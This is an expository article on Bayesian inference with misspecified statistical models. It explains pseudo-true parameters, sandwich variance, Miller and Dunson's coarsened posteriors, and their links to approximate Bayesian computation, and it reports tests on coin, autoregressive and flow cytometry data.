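# Coarsened posteriors, bagged posteriors and cut models: three remedies for Bayesian inference with a wrong model

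## What goes wrong when the model is wrong

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data in which probabilities express how plausible each candidate explanation is. The analyst starts from a statistical model: a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ, where every value stands for one way in which the data could have come about. The *prior*, π(θ), spreads probability over the values of θ before the data arrive. The *likelihood*, p(y; θ), gives the probability of the observed data y if θ were the right value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the total is one:

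$$\pi(\theta \mid y) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)}{\int \pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)\,d\theta}$$

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the distribution over θ given the data. Values of θ that make the data more probable gain weight relative to the others. An explanation outside the model family gets no weight, however well it fits the data.

Much of the theory behind Bayesian inference assumes that one of the candidate distributions is correct. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, Jewson (2026) calls a model correctly specified if the data follow p(·; θ) for some θ, and misspecified otherwise. This definition does not distinguish between faults in the data and faults in the model. An outlier, for example, may be a faulty reading or a sign that the model lacks a component. A bad prior usually does less lasting damage than a bad likelihood. In models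 with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows, but more data generally do not reduce the effect of misspecification.

Taken literally, this definition covers almost every model in use. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, therefore reserve the word for a model that the analyst is unwilling to act on as if it were correct. They cite the comparison with a clock, which people call right if its errors are too small to matter for their purpose. But whether a model's error matters depends on how much data there is. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, point out that small datasets lack the power to reveal small departures from a model, which gives the analyst some automatic protection. This protection disappears as datasets grow.

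### Where the posterior settles

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the model allows only two values for the probability of heads, 50 percent and 80 percent, with equal prior probability. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the data are about 4,700 times as probable under 50 percent as under 80 percent, so the posterior probability of a fair coin is above 0.999. After 1,000 tosses with the same share of heads, the ratio exceeds 10³⁶, and virtually all the posterior probability is on a wrong value.

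The quantity that decides such contests is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy. If the data really come from a distribution p₀, the divergence of the model distribution at θ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(X)}{p(X;\theta)}\right],$$

the average, over real data X, of the log ratio between the real probability and the model's. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. In the coin example it comes to about 0.020 for the value 50 percent and 0.105 for 80 percent. Each toss adds the difference, on average 0.085, to the log odds in favour of 50 percent, and the odds themselves therefore grow exponentially with the number of tosses.

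The *pseudo-true parameter*, θ\*, is the value of θ that minimizes the divergence. Because p₀ does not depend on θ, θ\* also maximizes the expected log-likelihood, so maximum likelihood estimation, the standard non-Bayesian method, converges to it.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain why the prior cannot prevent this. They write the posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem. Among all distributions Q over θ, it is the one that minimises

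$$-\int \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i;\theta)\,dQ(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi)}{n},$$

where n is the sample size. The integral measures misfit to the data, and it approaches a fixed function of Q as n grows. The KL term is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and the division by n drives it to zero. What is left is smallest when Q puts all its weight on θ\*. Nothing in the argument requires θ\* to fit well, only better than the other values on offer.

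As data accumulate, a standard posterior concentrates on the best-fitting version of a model, even if the model is wrong. Scientists do not reason this way about a model they know to be flawed. The standard cosmological model, for example, predicts a rate of expansion of the universe that measurements contradict, and McLatchie and colleagues observe that more of the same unexplained data would not make anyone surer of the best-fitting version of the theory.

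The mathematics of this concentration goes back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), which showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set of values called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but may contain several values when the model is wrong. The posterior then need not converge, which causes instability between competing models that fit about equally well. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the analysis to models too flexible to describe with finitely many parameters, and again found that the posterior gathers near the points of smallest KL divergence.

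For ordinary models with finitely many parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, gave conditions under which the posterior concentrates around a unique θ\* with a spread proportional to 1/√n, the same rate as when the model is correct. Besides smoothness, the main requirements are that the prior puts some probability near θ\* and that statistical tests can distinguish θ\* from distant values. These conditions are about as mild as those for a correct model.

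### How wide the posterior is

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior in a well-behaved model approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. This distribution is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. When the model is right, the theorem justifies reading a Bayesian 95 percent interval from a large sample as a confidence interval, one that contains the true value in 95 percent of repeated datasets.

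Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that the normal shape survives misspecification but that this reading of the interval does not. Two quantities account for the difference. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, define them, for a single parameter, as

$$J = -\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log p(X;\theta)\right], \qquad I = \mathrm{Var}\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(X;\theta)\right],$$

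both at θ = θ\* and with X drawn from the real process. J is the average curvature of the log-likelihood: the larger it is, the more steeply the log-likelihood falls away on either side of θ\*. I measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. (With several parameters both become matrices.) In large samples,

- the posterior has variance J⁻¹/n;
- the estimate θ̂, computed afresh on many datasets of the same size, has variance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n.

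Statisticians call the latter the *sandwich variance*, because I sits between two copies of J⁻¹. When θ̂ is close to θ\*, the error θ̂ − θ\* is roughly J⁻¹ times the average slope over the n observations. That average has variance I/n, and the factor J⁻¹ enters twice when the error is squared. The posterior's width, by contrast, is set by the curvature of the log-likelihood alone, so it does not depend on I.

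The two variances agree when the model is right because then I = J. This follows from the fact that the model's probabilities add up to one at every θ. Differentiating ∫ p(x; θ) dx = 1 once shows that the slope averages zero under the model. Differentiating it again gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log p(X;\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(X;\theta)\right)^{2}\right] = 0,$$

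where the averages run over data that the model itself generates. If the real data follow the model at θ\*, the equation is just −J + I = 0, and the sandwich J⁻¹IJ⁻¹ reduces to J⁻¹. If the real data come from some other distribution, the averages in I and J run over that distribution, and nothing forces them to match.

All of this can happen with ordinary models. The classical proofs require technical smoothness conditions, but *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions for both correct and wrong models that instead require the log-likelihood and log prior to be concave.

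The simplest case is estimating the mean of a normal distribution when the model fixes the variance of each observation at 1 but the real variance is σ². Then J = 1 and I = σ², so the posterior has standard deviation 1/√n while the estimate has standard deviation σ/√n. Kleijn and van der Vaart use this case to show that posterior intervals can be too narrow or too wide, to any extent. A 95 percent interval almost never contains the true mean when σ is far above 1, and almost always contains it when σ is far below 1, because the interval is then much wider than it needs to be.

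### Three separate harms

Misspecification can put the posterior in the wrong place, give it the wrong width, or, in a model made of several modules, let an error in one module spread to another. Coarsening mainly addresses the first problem, bagging the second, and cut models the third.

A posterior is in the wrong place when the pseudo-true parameter is not the quantity the analyst wanted to know. Miller and Dunson give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin and slightly corrupting the records, so that 51 percent of them show heads. With enough tosses, the posterior probability that the coin is fair goes to zero. No test of fit would detect the problem, because the model includes a coin with a 51 percent chance of heads. The corruption means that θ no longer measures the fairness of the coin, and the data alone cannot reveal that.

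The displacement can be large. Jewson's review stresses that the KL-closest value is sensitive to outliers, because −log p(y; θ) grows without limit as p(y; θ) approaches zero. If 1 percent of readings come from a broken instrument that always reports 1,000, and the rest centre on 0, the pseudo-true mean of a normal model is 10, which describes neither group.

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, examine how much anyone should care about the pseudo-true value. They quote the econometrician Halbert White's 1982 warning that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". They then consider a Bayesian who observes the distribution of the data without sampling error and knows that the model's equations may not hold exactly. For a family of models linear in the parameter, they find that this person's beliefs about the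 true quantity concentrate on the pseudo-true value only under priors that treat the misspecification as negligible. Seemingly small changes to those priors undo the result. The data can set a lower limit on how wrong the model is, but no upper limit.

Andrews and colleagues construct intervals around the pseudo-true value that widen as the model's best fit gets worse. Averaged over the prior, these intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. This guarantee holds for priors under which no direction of error is more likely than another, so it does not cover an analyst who suspects a bias in one particular direction, as with corrupted records that favour heads.

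A posterior can have the wrong width even when its centre is exactly right. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, drew six datasets of 100 observations with a standard deviation of 5, fitted a normal model that fixed it at 1, and found that five of the six 95 percent intervals missed the true mean. Frequent misses are expected here. The posterior interval reaches about 0.2 to either side of the estimate, where a correctly calibrated one would reach about 1, so it contains the true mean only about 30 percent of the time. A larger sample shrinks both intervals in proportion, so this coverage does not improve. Correcting the width does not move the centre. An interval with the sandwich variance covers θ\* as often as it should, whatever θ\* represents.

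Errors can spread in models that join several *modules*, each with its own data and parameters. *Better together* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model of air pollution and health, in which one module uses climate science and monitoring stations and the other uses medical science and patient records. An analyst may trust one module, with parameters φ and data Z, but suspect another, with parameters θ and data Y, that also depends on φ. When Bayes' rule is applied to the whole model, Y also affects the posterior for φ, through what statisticians call a feedback term. If both modules are right, this helps, because φ is estimated from all the evidence. But if the suspect module is wrong, the estimate of φ moves towards values that make Y look probable under a wrong description, and patient records can distort pollution estimates that would have been accurate if based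 on the monitoring stations alone.

Nott and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 100 groups of ten observations each. One group's average lies far outside the range that the suspect module makes plausible, and the standard posterior misjudges that group's noise level even though the noise module is correct. A high noise level makes the outlying average less surprising, so the misfit in one module causes an error in the other. Jacob and colleagues note that such contamination is often unpredictable, and that analysts frequently know beforehand which module to worry about. In drug research, for instance, the module for what the body does to a drug generally rests on firmer science than the module for what the drug does to the body.

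## Coarsening: conditioning on data that are close, not equal

Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the event that the model generated exactly the observed data. If someone miscopied a few records, or ran some of the experiments under slightly different conditions, that event did not happen. Miller and Dunson keep the model and the prior but condition on the weaker event that the model generated data close to the observed data. They call the result a *coarsened posterior*.

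### The construction

The method assumes that the data came about as follows:

1. One parameter value, θ_I, describes the true state of affairs, such as the real fairness of a coin.
2. The model with θ = θ_I generates ideal data X₁, …, Xₙ, which nobody observes.
3. Some unknown process perturbs the ideal data and leaves the observed data y₁, …, yₙ.
4. The perturbation is small: a discrepancy d(X, y), which measures how far apart the two datasets are, is below a tolerance R.

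The discrepancy compares the datasets as distributions, not record by record. For a coin, it depends only on the share of heads in each. An analyst who knows how the perturbation works, and can easily model it, should simply add it to the model. Coarsening is for cases where the process is unknown or too complicated. Since the analyst seldom knows the size of the perturbation either, R has a prior distribution of its own, independent of θ and X. The coarsened posterior is then

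$$\pi\big(\theta \mid d(X,y) < R\big) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\; P\big(d(X,y) < R \mid \theta\big).$$

The last factor is the probability that a dataset simulated at θ would fall within the tolerance of the real one. It replaces the likelihood, which is the probability of an exact match. Miller and Dunson argue that this is still valid Bayesian inference, but based on limited information.

### From a tolerance to a power

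Evaluating the formula directly would require simulating whole datasets at every value of θ. Miller and Dunson avoid this by using relative entropy as the discrepancy and giving R an exponential distribution with rate α, so the mean tolerance is 1/α. A simulated dataset at discrepancy d then gets weight e^(−αd), the probability that R exceeds d. This weight is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the discrepancy grows.

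In a large sample, data simulated at θ closely follow p_θ and the observed data closely follow p₀, so the discrepancy approaches KL(p₀‖p_θ). The factor that replaces the likelihood approaches

$$e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_\theta)} = e^{-\alpha\int p_0 \log p_0}\;\cdot\; e^{\,\alpha\int p_0 \log p_\theta}.$$

The first term on the right does not involve θ, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized. The exponential distribution is used because it makes this term cancel, which avoids having to estimate the density of the data. The integral in the second term is the expected log-likelihood, and the sample average (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ; θ) estimates it. Substituting this average leaves the ordinary likelihood raised to the power α/n.

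In a sample much smaller than α, the tolerance is so tight that conditioning on closeness is almost the same as conditioning on an exact match, and the power should be 1. Miller and Dunson cover both cases with one formula:

$$\pi\big(\theta \mid d(X,y) < R\big) \;\approx\; \text{const}\cdot \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i;\theta)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}.$$

A *power posterior* is a posterior computed with the likelihood raised to a power between 0 and 1. It usually takes no more work to compute than an ordinary posterior, and existing algorithms often need only small changes.

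The coin shows where α + n comes from. If θ is the probability of heads, the share of heads in the ideal data varies around θ with variance θ(1−θ)/n. The weight e^(−αd) acts roughly like a second, independent error with variance θ(1−θ)/α. The two variances add up to θ(1−θ)(1/n + 1/α), which is the variance of the share of heads in nα/(n+α) = nζ tosses. Miller and Dunson do this calculation for any data with finitely many possible values.

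The product nζ is the *effective sample size*, meaning that the posterior is only as concentrated as it would be with nζ observations. This size never exceeds α, however large the dataset. If α is 1,250, for example, 100 observations count as 93, 1,250 as 625, 10,000 as 1,111, and a million as 1,248.

Miller and Dunson prove, under mild conditions, that the approximation is good when n is much larger or much smaller than α. For n between these extremes, the evidence for it is the variance argument and numerical checks. Miller and Dunson write that its accuracy needs further study.

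The shrinking power distinguishes coarsening from earlier uses of power posteriors, which fixed the power in advance. With a fixed power of one half, a million observations count as half a million, and the posterior still concentrates on a single value. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) considers a shrinking power, 1/√n, which gives an effective sample size of √n. The posterior still concentrates, but its width shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4), compared with the usual n^(−1/2). The power in coarsening falls like α/n, which is just fast enough for the effective sample size to level off.

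### A coin with corrupted records

Suppose experimenters want to know whether a coin is fair. They give fairness a prior probability of one half and, if the coin is unfair, put a uniform prior on the probability of heads. They expect recording errors to shift the share of heads by about 0.02. Near one half, the relative entropy between two shares that differ by ε is about 2ε². Setting the mean tolerance 1/α equal to 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 gives α = 1,250.

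If m tosses count and a share x of them are heads, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 1/(1 + B), where

$$B = 2^{m}\int_0^1 \theta^{mx}(1-\theta)^{m(1-x)}\,d\theta \;\approx\; e^{\,m\,\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi x(1-x)}{m}}$$

and KL is the relative entropy between a share of x and a share of one half. B compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data, and values above 1 favour an unfair coin. The exponential grows with the misfit of a fair coin. The square root is a penalty on the unfair-coin hypothesis for spreading its probability over many values of θ that fit badly. The standard posterior uses m = n and the coarsened one uses m = nζ. A million tosses give the following results:

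| Posterior | Share of heads | Tosses that count (m) | m × KL | B | Probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 1,000,000 | 200 | about 10⁸⁴ | about 10⁻⁸⁴ |
| Coarsened | 51% | 1,248 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.96 |
| Coarsened | 56% | 1,248 | 9.0 | 288 | 0.003 |

With 51 percent heads, the standard posterior also favours a fair coin at first, but it reaches even odds at about 24,000 tosses and then moves rapidly towards certainty that the coin is unfair. The coarsened posterior probability that the coin is fair stays at 0.96 however many tosses follow. With 56 percent heads, the shift is three times the expected size, and the coarsened posterior also rejects fairness. Because the coin example is simple, Miller and Dunson could compute the coarsened posterior exactly. On their plots, which average over 1,000 simulated datasets, they could not distinguish it from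 the power approximation.

With unlimited data, the coarsened posterior gives a fair coin and a biased one equal probability at about 53.7 percent heads, so the tolerance of 0.02 is not a sharp boundary. Even if the coin is fair and the records are perfect, the probability of fairness never rises above 0.97, because coarsening limits the evidence to what 1,250 tosses would provide.

### What the choice of discrepancy buys

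Miller and Dunson prove that, in large samples, the coarsened posterior changes only slightly when the data distribution changes by a small amount, as measured by the chosen discrepancy. The standard posterior lacks this property because it weights each θ by roughly e^(−n KL), so a slight change in the divergence changes the weight enormously when n is large. Coarsening replaces n in that exponent with the constant α.

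Relative entropy protects against slight changes of shape, such as groups in the data that do not quite follow the model's bell curves. It does not protect against outliers, because raising the likelihood to a power multiplies every observation's log-likelihood by the same number, so the best-fitting parameter value does not change. In the earlier example of the broken instrument, where the valid readings centre on 0 but the pseudo-true mean is 10, coarsening a normal model of variance 1 with α = 100 gives a posterior centred near 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In an experiment in *Adaptation of the Tuning Parameter in General Bayesian Inference with Robust Divergence* (2021), a power posterior fitted to data with 20 percent outliers was completely separate from the one fitted to clean data.

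Jacobs, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport*, therefore say that coarsening addresses the coverage of Bayesian intervals but not the fact that they surround the wrong target. This is right for relative entropy, and Miller and Dunson themselves write that, for a model of given complexity, coarsened estimates have much the same bias as standard ones. Coarsening helps when comparing hypotheses, or simpler models with more complex ones, where a standard posterior puts nearly all its probability on one answer because of a tiny misfit. In the coin example, the best estimate if the coin is unfair is still 51 percent heads, but a fair coin remains plausible.

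For outliers, Miller and Dunson suggest a different discrepancy, the first Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Jacobs and colleagues object that Wasserstein distance is not robust to outliers either, and they show that a small contaminated fraction can pull the best-fitting normal mean arbitrarily far away. However, their example uses the second Wasserstein distance, which squares the distances and makes the best fit the plain average, 10 for the instrument. Without squaring, the best-fitting centre is the median of the gaps between matching quantiles of the data and the model, about 0.01 for the instrument. The objection therefore does not apply to the first Wasserstein distance, at least for estimating a centre. The drawback is computational, because the cancellation that produces a simple power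 posterior is specific to relative entropy.

A single α also treats every part of the model as equally wrong. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that coarsening could add a spurious cluster when one of two clusters departed further from the model than the other.

### Uncertainty that more data do not remove

As the sample grows, the coarsened posterior converges to a fixed distribution that generally has positive width. When distance is measured by relative entropy and the tolerance is exponentially distributed, this limit is proportional to π(θ) e^(−α KL(p₀‖p_θ)). If the tolerance is instead a fixed number, the limit is the prior restricted to values of θ whose distributions lie within that distance of p₀.

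McLatchie and colleagues' optimisation problem also shows this. In a power posterior, the penalty for moving away from the prior is divided by nζ instead of n. Since nζ never exceeds α, the penalty doesn't disappear as n grows.

Miller and Dunson consider this an advantage. If an unknown process has perturbed the data, more data from the same process cannot reveal what the unperturbed data looked like.

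The argument depends on the tolerance matching the real perturbation. If the perturbation is smaller than expected, the posterior is wider than necessary, and estimates of model complexity tend to be too low. The posterior intervals are also not guaranteed to contain the truth at a stated rate, and Miller and Dunson list such a guarantee as an open problem. How to set α is therefore a central practical question.

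### Kinship with approximate Bayesian computation

The formula for the coarsened posterior was already familiar from *approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC), a family of methods for models whose likelihood is too hard to calculate but which can be used to simulate data. Such models are common in genetics and epidemiology. The basic algorithm draws θ from the prior, simulates a dataset at that θ, and keeps θ if the simulated data lie within a distance δ of the real data. The kept values form an approximate posterior, which is exact when δ = 0 and approaches the prior as δ grows.

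*Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results under the assumption of model error* (Wilkinson, 2008) shows that the approximate posterior is also the exact posterior of a different model. In that model, the real data equal the simulator's output at its best setting plus an error, and every error within δ is equally likely. The chance that the algorithm keeps a given θ is proportional to the probability of the real data under this model, so the kept values follow its exact posterior. Wilkinson's example is a 1999 study of human population history based on 445 Y chromosomes. The study reduced the data to three summary numbers and used a tolerance of 10 percent. One of these numbers, the count of distinct genetic types, was 316, so the tolerance amounted to assuming that the true count was equally likely to be anywhere from 284 to 348.

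Wilkinson also replaced the sharp cut-off with an acceptance probability that decreases with the distance d according to the assumed distribution of the error. Accepting a simulated dataset with probability e^(−αd) gives the coarsened posterior with an exponential tolerance. For the coin, one could draw θ, simulate a million tosses, and keep θ with that probability.

Most users of ABC want the standard posterior and make δ as small as their computing power allows, whereas an analyst who uses coarsening wants to avoid the standard posterior and chooses a tolerance that represents a real belief about errors. Miller and Dunson also assume that the likelihood is easy to calculate, which makes the power approximation possible.

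Miller and Dunson argue that adding an error term for each observation produces another model that is as likely to be wrong as the first. For example, if the model is a mixture of normal distributions and the added errors are normal, the result is again such a mixture, with larger variances. A tolerance on the distribution of the whole dataset allows for departures that independent errors in single observations cannot produce.

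### Updating in stages

Under Bayes' rule, using the posterior from one batch of data as the prior for a second gives the same result as analyzing both batches together. Coarsened posteriors generally lack this property. With α = 1,250, two batches of 1,250 tosses count as 625 tosses each, or 1,250 in total, if the analyst processes them one after the other. If the analyst processes all 2,500 tosses together, they count as only 833.

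The protection disappears when the analyst splits the data into many batches and coarsens each one separately. A million tosses split into a thousand batches count as about 556,000 tosses. With 51 percent heads, the probability that the coin is fair falls below 10⁻⁴⁵.

Miller and Dunson acknowledge the problem and reply that Bayes' rule is not the only rational way to revise beliefs. They point to Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule for partial information, but do not develop it into a procedure for data that arrive in stages. The rules of probability still hold. Coarsening each batch separately is correct if each has its own independent perturbation, since independent errors tend to average out, but not if one persistent fault, such as a clerk who favours heads, affects every batch. With such a fault, the analyst can keep the combined likelihood of all the data so far and recompute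 the power α/(α+n) whenever n grows. For the coin, this means storing only the number of heads and tosses.

### Whether a robust prior could do the same job

The other objection is that a more cautious prior might make coarsening unnecessary. Miller and Dunson answer that the likelihood overwhelms any such prior as the sample grows. They also tried a leading robust prior for choosing which variables to include in a linear regression, and the results were just as sensitive to small errors in the model as with a more informative prior.

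Their second answer is that a prior expresses what the analyst believes about a parameter before knowing what kind of evidence will arrive. Suppose θ is a person's height. The evidence may be the person's own report, a measurement, the heights of the parents or a photograph. Each calls for a different likelihood, and some of these likelihoods are much less accurate than others. The right amount of coarsening depends on that accuracy, which has nothing to do with prior beliefs about the height.

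Part of the objection's appeal comes from penalized regression, where an analyst minimizes a measure of misfit plus a penalty for complexity. Only the relative weight of the two terms affects the solution, so weakening one is the same as strengthening the other. But a posterior has a width as well as a peak, and doubling both the log-likelihood and the log prior makes it narrower without moving the peak.

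These replies show that a prior cannot replace coarsening, but coarsening makes the choice of prior matter more. Because the data never count for more than α observations, the prior's influence never fades. Suppose the experimenters had assumed that an unfair coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, rather than anywhere between 0 and 1. B would be five times as large, and with 51 percent heads the coarsened probability of a fair coin would be 0.81 instead of 0.96, however many more tosses they recorded.

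## How much to coarsen, and how coarsening performed in tests

The coin experimenters could set α because they had some idea of how badly the records might be wrong. For such cases, Miller and Dunson suggest a rule of thumb of setting α to N to ignore any departure from the model that would take at least N observations to detect. Many analysts have no such figure and need to use the data to choose α.

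### The calibration curve

Miller and Dunson propose using a graph to choose α. The analyst computes the coarsened posterior for many values of α. For each value, the analyst plots the average log-likelihood of the data under that posterior, which measures fit, against the average complexity of the model, such as its number of clusters. These points form a *calibration curve*. Fit improves as α grows, because the data count for more. If the curve rises steeply at low complexity and then flattens, the analyst picks an α at the bend, or cusp, because beyond it the model gains a little fit by adding a lot of complexity.

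For the coin, complexity is the posterior probability that the coin is unfair. The curves for a million tosses depend on the share of heads:

- With 50 percent heads, the best fit comes at very low complexity with α infinite, so there is no reason to coarsen.
- With 51 percent, the curve has a cusp near α = 2,500, and values from about 1,200 to 4,000 lie close to it. Anywhere in that range the probability that the coin is fair is about 0.96, so the exact choice hardly matters.
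- With 75 percent, there is no cusp, and only an unfair coin fits well. Miller and Dunson would not coarsen here, because they find so large a perturbation implausible.

That last judgment does not come from the data. A clerk who recorded half of all tails as heads would also make a fair coin appear to land heads 75 percent of the time. The curve relies on the presumption that a simple model with a small error is more believable than a complex one, and the prior partly determines what counts as small.

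An analyst who distrusts this presumption can report results for a range of α. The analyst can also estimate α by comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. If relative entropy is the measure of difference, this requires estimating the data's density, which is hard in more than a few dimensions. If similar datasets with known answers exist, the analyst can instead choose the α that works best on those.

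### Sorting blood cells

Miller and Dunson used this last approach in their main test on real data. A flow cytometer passes cells one by one through a laser beam and measures several properties of each. Cells of one type tend to form a cluster in the measurements, and experts traditionally draw the cluster boundaries by hand. The test used 12 datasets from a study of graft-versus-host disease, a complication of blood and marrow transplants. Each dataset contained four measurements per cell from one blood sample.

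The model was a mixture of up to 20 normal distributions. Real cell populations are not normally distributed, so a standard posterior uses several normal distributions to describe one population. In a dataset of 23,377 cells where the expert identified three populations, this posterior typically had 13 clusters that each held more than 2 percent of the cells.

Common algorithms for mixtures do not work directly when the likelihood is raised to a power. Miller and Dunson therefore used an approximation in which each cell joins a cluster by the ordinary rule but counts as only a fraction ζ of a cell when the algorithm updates the cluster's size and shape. In simulations, this approximation gave results similar to those of a method that targets the power posterior itself.

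To score a clustering against the expert's, they used the F-measure. If A stands for the expert's groups, B for the computed clusters and N for the number of labelled cells, it is

$$F = \sum_{A} \frac{|A|}{N}\,\max_{B}\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

Each expert group gets a score for its overlap with the best-matching cluster, and larger groups count more toward the overall score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On datasets 1 to 6, α = 200 gave the highest average score, so Miller and Dunson used that value on datasets 7 to 12. With α = 200, the 23,377 cells mentioned above carry the weight of 198 cells.

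The table also includes scores that Li and colleagues obtained on the same data with the elbow method, a rule from the 1950s that stops adding clusters when another would barely reduce the spread within clusters.

| Test dataset | Standard posterior | Coarsened, α = 200 | Elbow method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.532 | 0.667 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.478 | 0.875 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.619 | 0.931 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
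| 11 | 0.542 | 0.989 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.585 | 0.993 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Coarsening beat the standard posterior on every dataset, and Miller and Dunson judge its scores comparable to the best results from algorithms designed for this kind of data. On dataset 7, where coarsening scored lowest, raising α to 500 lifted the score from 0.667 to 0.937. The higher score is not a fair test result, because choosing 500 required the expert's labels, but it shows that a single α did not suit all the samples. Li and colleagues point out that the best α also varied widely among the six training datasets.

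The elbow column shows that a much simpler rule did slightly better than coarsening on this task, which weakens the case for coarsening here. The elbow method may not do better elsewhere, since it tended to find too few clusters in Li and colleagues' simulations with two or three measurements per observation.

### Why a power restores the penalty on complexity

Simulations allow a stricter test than real cells, for which the expert's labels stand in for the truth. Miller and Dunson generated data from mixtures of two and four normal distributions, slightly distorted their shapes, and chose α from the calibration curve. As the sample grew to 20,000, the standard posterior kept adding clusters, while the coarsened posterior strongly favoured the true number of clusters.

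Their other simulation used an autoregressive model, which predicts each value in a series from the k values before it:

$$x_t = \theta_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_k x_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where ε is random noise and k is the order of the model. The true order was 4, with coefficients ¼, ¼, −¼ and ¼, but Miller and Dunson added a small wave, ½ sin t, which the model does not include. With 10,000 observations, the calibration curve had its cusp near α = 250, and values from 200 to 600 were about as good. As the series grew longer, the standard posterior moved to orders far above 4, because additional terms can partly imitate the wave. The coarsened posterior settled on a distribution that favoured order 4.

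The reason lies in how Bayesian model comparison penalizes complexity. In a large sample, the log probability that a model of order k gives to the data is roughly

$$n\,\ell_k - \frac{k}{2}\log n,$$

where ℓₖ is the average log-likelihood per observation at the model's best fit. The second term is the penalty for spreading the prior over more possibilities, as with the unfair coin. The benefit of a better fit grows in proportion to n, but the penalty grows only with log n. If the model is correct, terms beyond the true order bring no lasting improvement in fit, so the penalty is enough to exclude them. If the model is slightly wrong, they do bring a small improvement, and with enough data this outweighs any penalty.

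A power likelihood replaces n with the effective sample size nζ in both the fit term and the complexity penalty. Suppose one more coefficient improves the log-likelihood by 0.001 per observation. With 10,000 observations, the total improvement is 10 and the added penalty is 4.6, so the standard posterior favors the larger model. With α = 250, the effective sample size is 244, the improvement is 0.24 and the penalty is 2.7, so the coarsened posterior favors the smaller model. A longer series does not change this result, because the effective sample size never exceeds 250.

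### Where coarsening fails

By the same arithmetic, coarsening can hide real structure. In the simulated series without the wave, the fourth coefficient improves the fit by about 0.033 per observation. At α = 250, that improvement counts for 8.1, well above the penalty for including the coefficient. At α = 50, it would count for only 1.7 against a penalty of 2.0, and the coarsened posterior would tend to drop the coefficient no matter how long the series was.

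Coarsening barely moves the estimates within a given model, so it should help most with the choice of complexity, but it can fail there too. The spurious cluster mentioned earlier comes from an appendix in which Li and colleagues simulate two equal-sized clusters, at −3 and 3, and fit a mixture of normal distributions with α chosen at the cusp of the calibration curve. Coarsening performed well when both clusters were strongly lopsided. When one was strongly lopsided and the other only mildly so, it split the strongly lopsided cluster, giving three in total, because the single α was too high for the cluster that fitted badly.

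Unequal cluster sizes also cause trouble. When one cluster held 95 percent of the data, the other held 5 percent, and both were strongly skewed, coarsening again added a component to the large cluster. A likely reason is that the same misfit per observation counts 19 times as much in the large cluster as in the small one. An analyst could lower α until the large cluster had only one component, but at α = 200, for example, the small cluster would count as only ten observations.

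Li and colleagues' own method measures the misfit of each cluster separately. For each candidate number of clusters K, it fits the model once, computes the divergence Dₖ between each fitted cluster and the data assigned to it, and adds up max(0, Dₖ − ρ), which ignores misfit below a tolerance ρ. It then picks the smallest K with the lowest total. They prove that this finds the right number of clusters in large samples if ρ is right and every model with fewer clusters fits clearly worse. Coarsening has no comparable guarantee. It is also slower, because a calibration curve takes dozens of simulation runs. On the cytometry data, coarsening took 30 hours and their method took 2. Users of their method still have to choose ρ from labelled data or from a plot much like the calibration curve.

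A better model also leaves less misfit for coarsening to handle. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (Gorsky, Chan and Ma, 2020) models clusters as skewed and uses coarsening for the remaining misfit, such as tails heavier than the model allows.

### Choosing a learning rate

Many statisticians use power posteriors without the coarsening argument. They call the power the *learning rate*, written η. Of the many rules for setting it, some match the width of the posterior to the variation of the estimate across repeated datasets, and others are designed to give good predictions.

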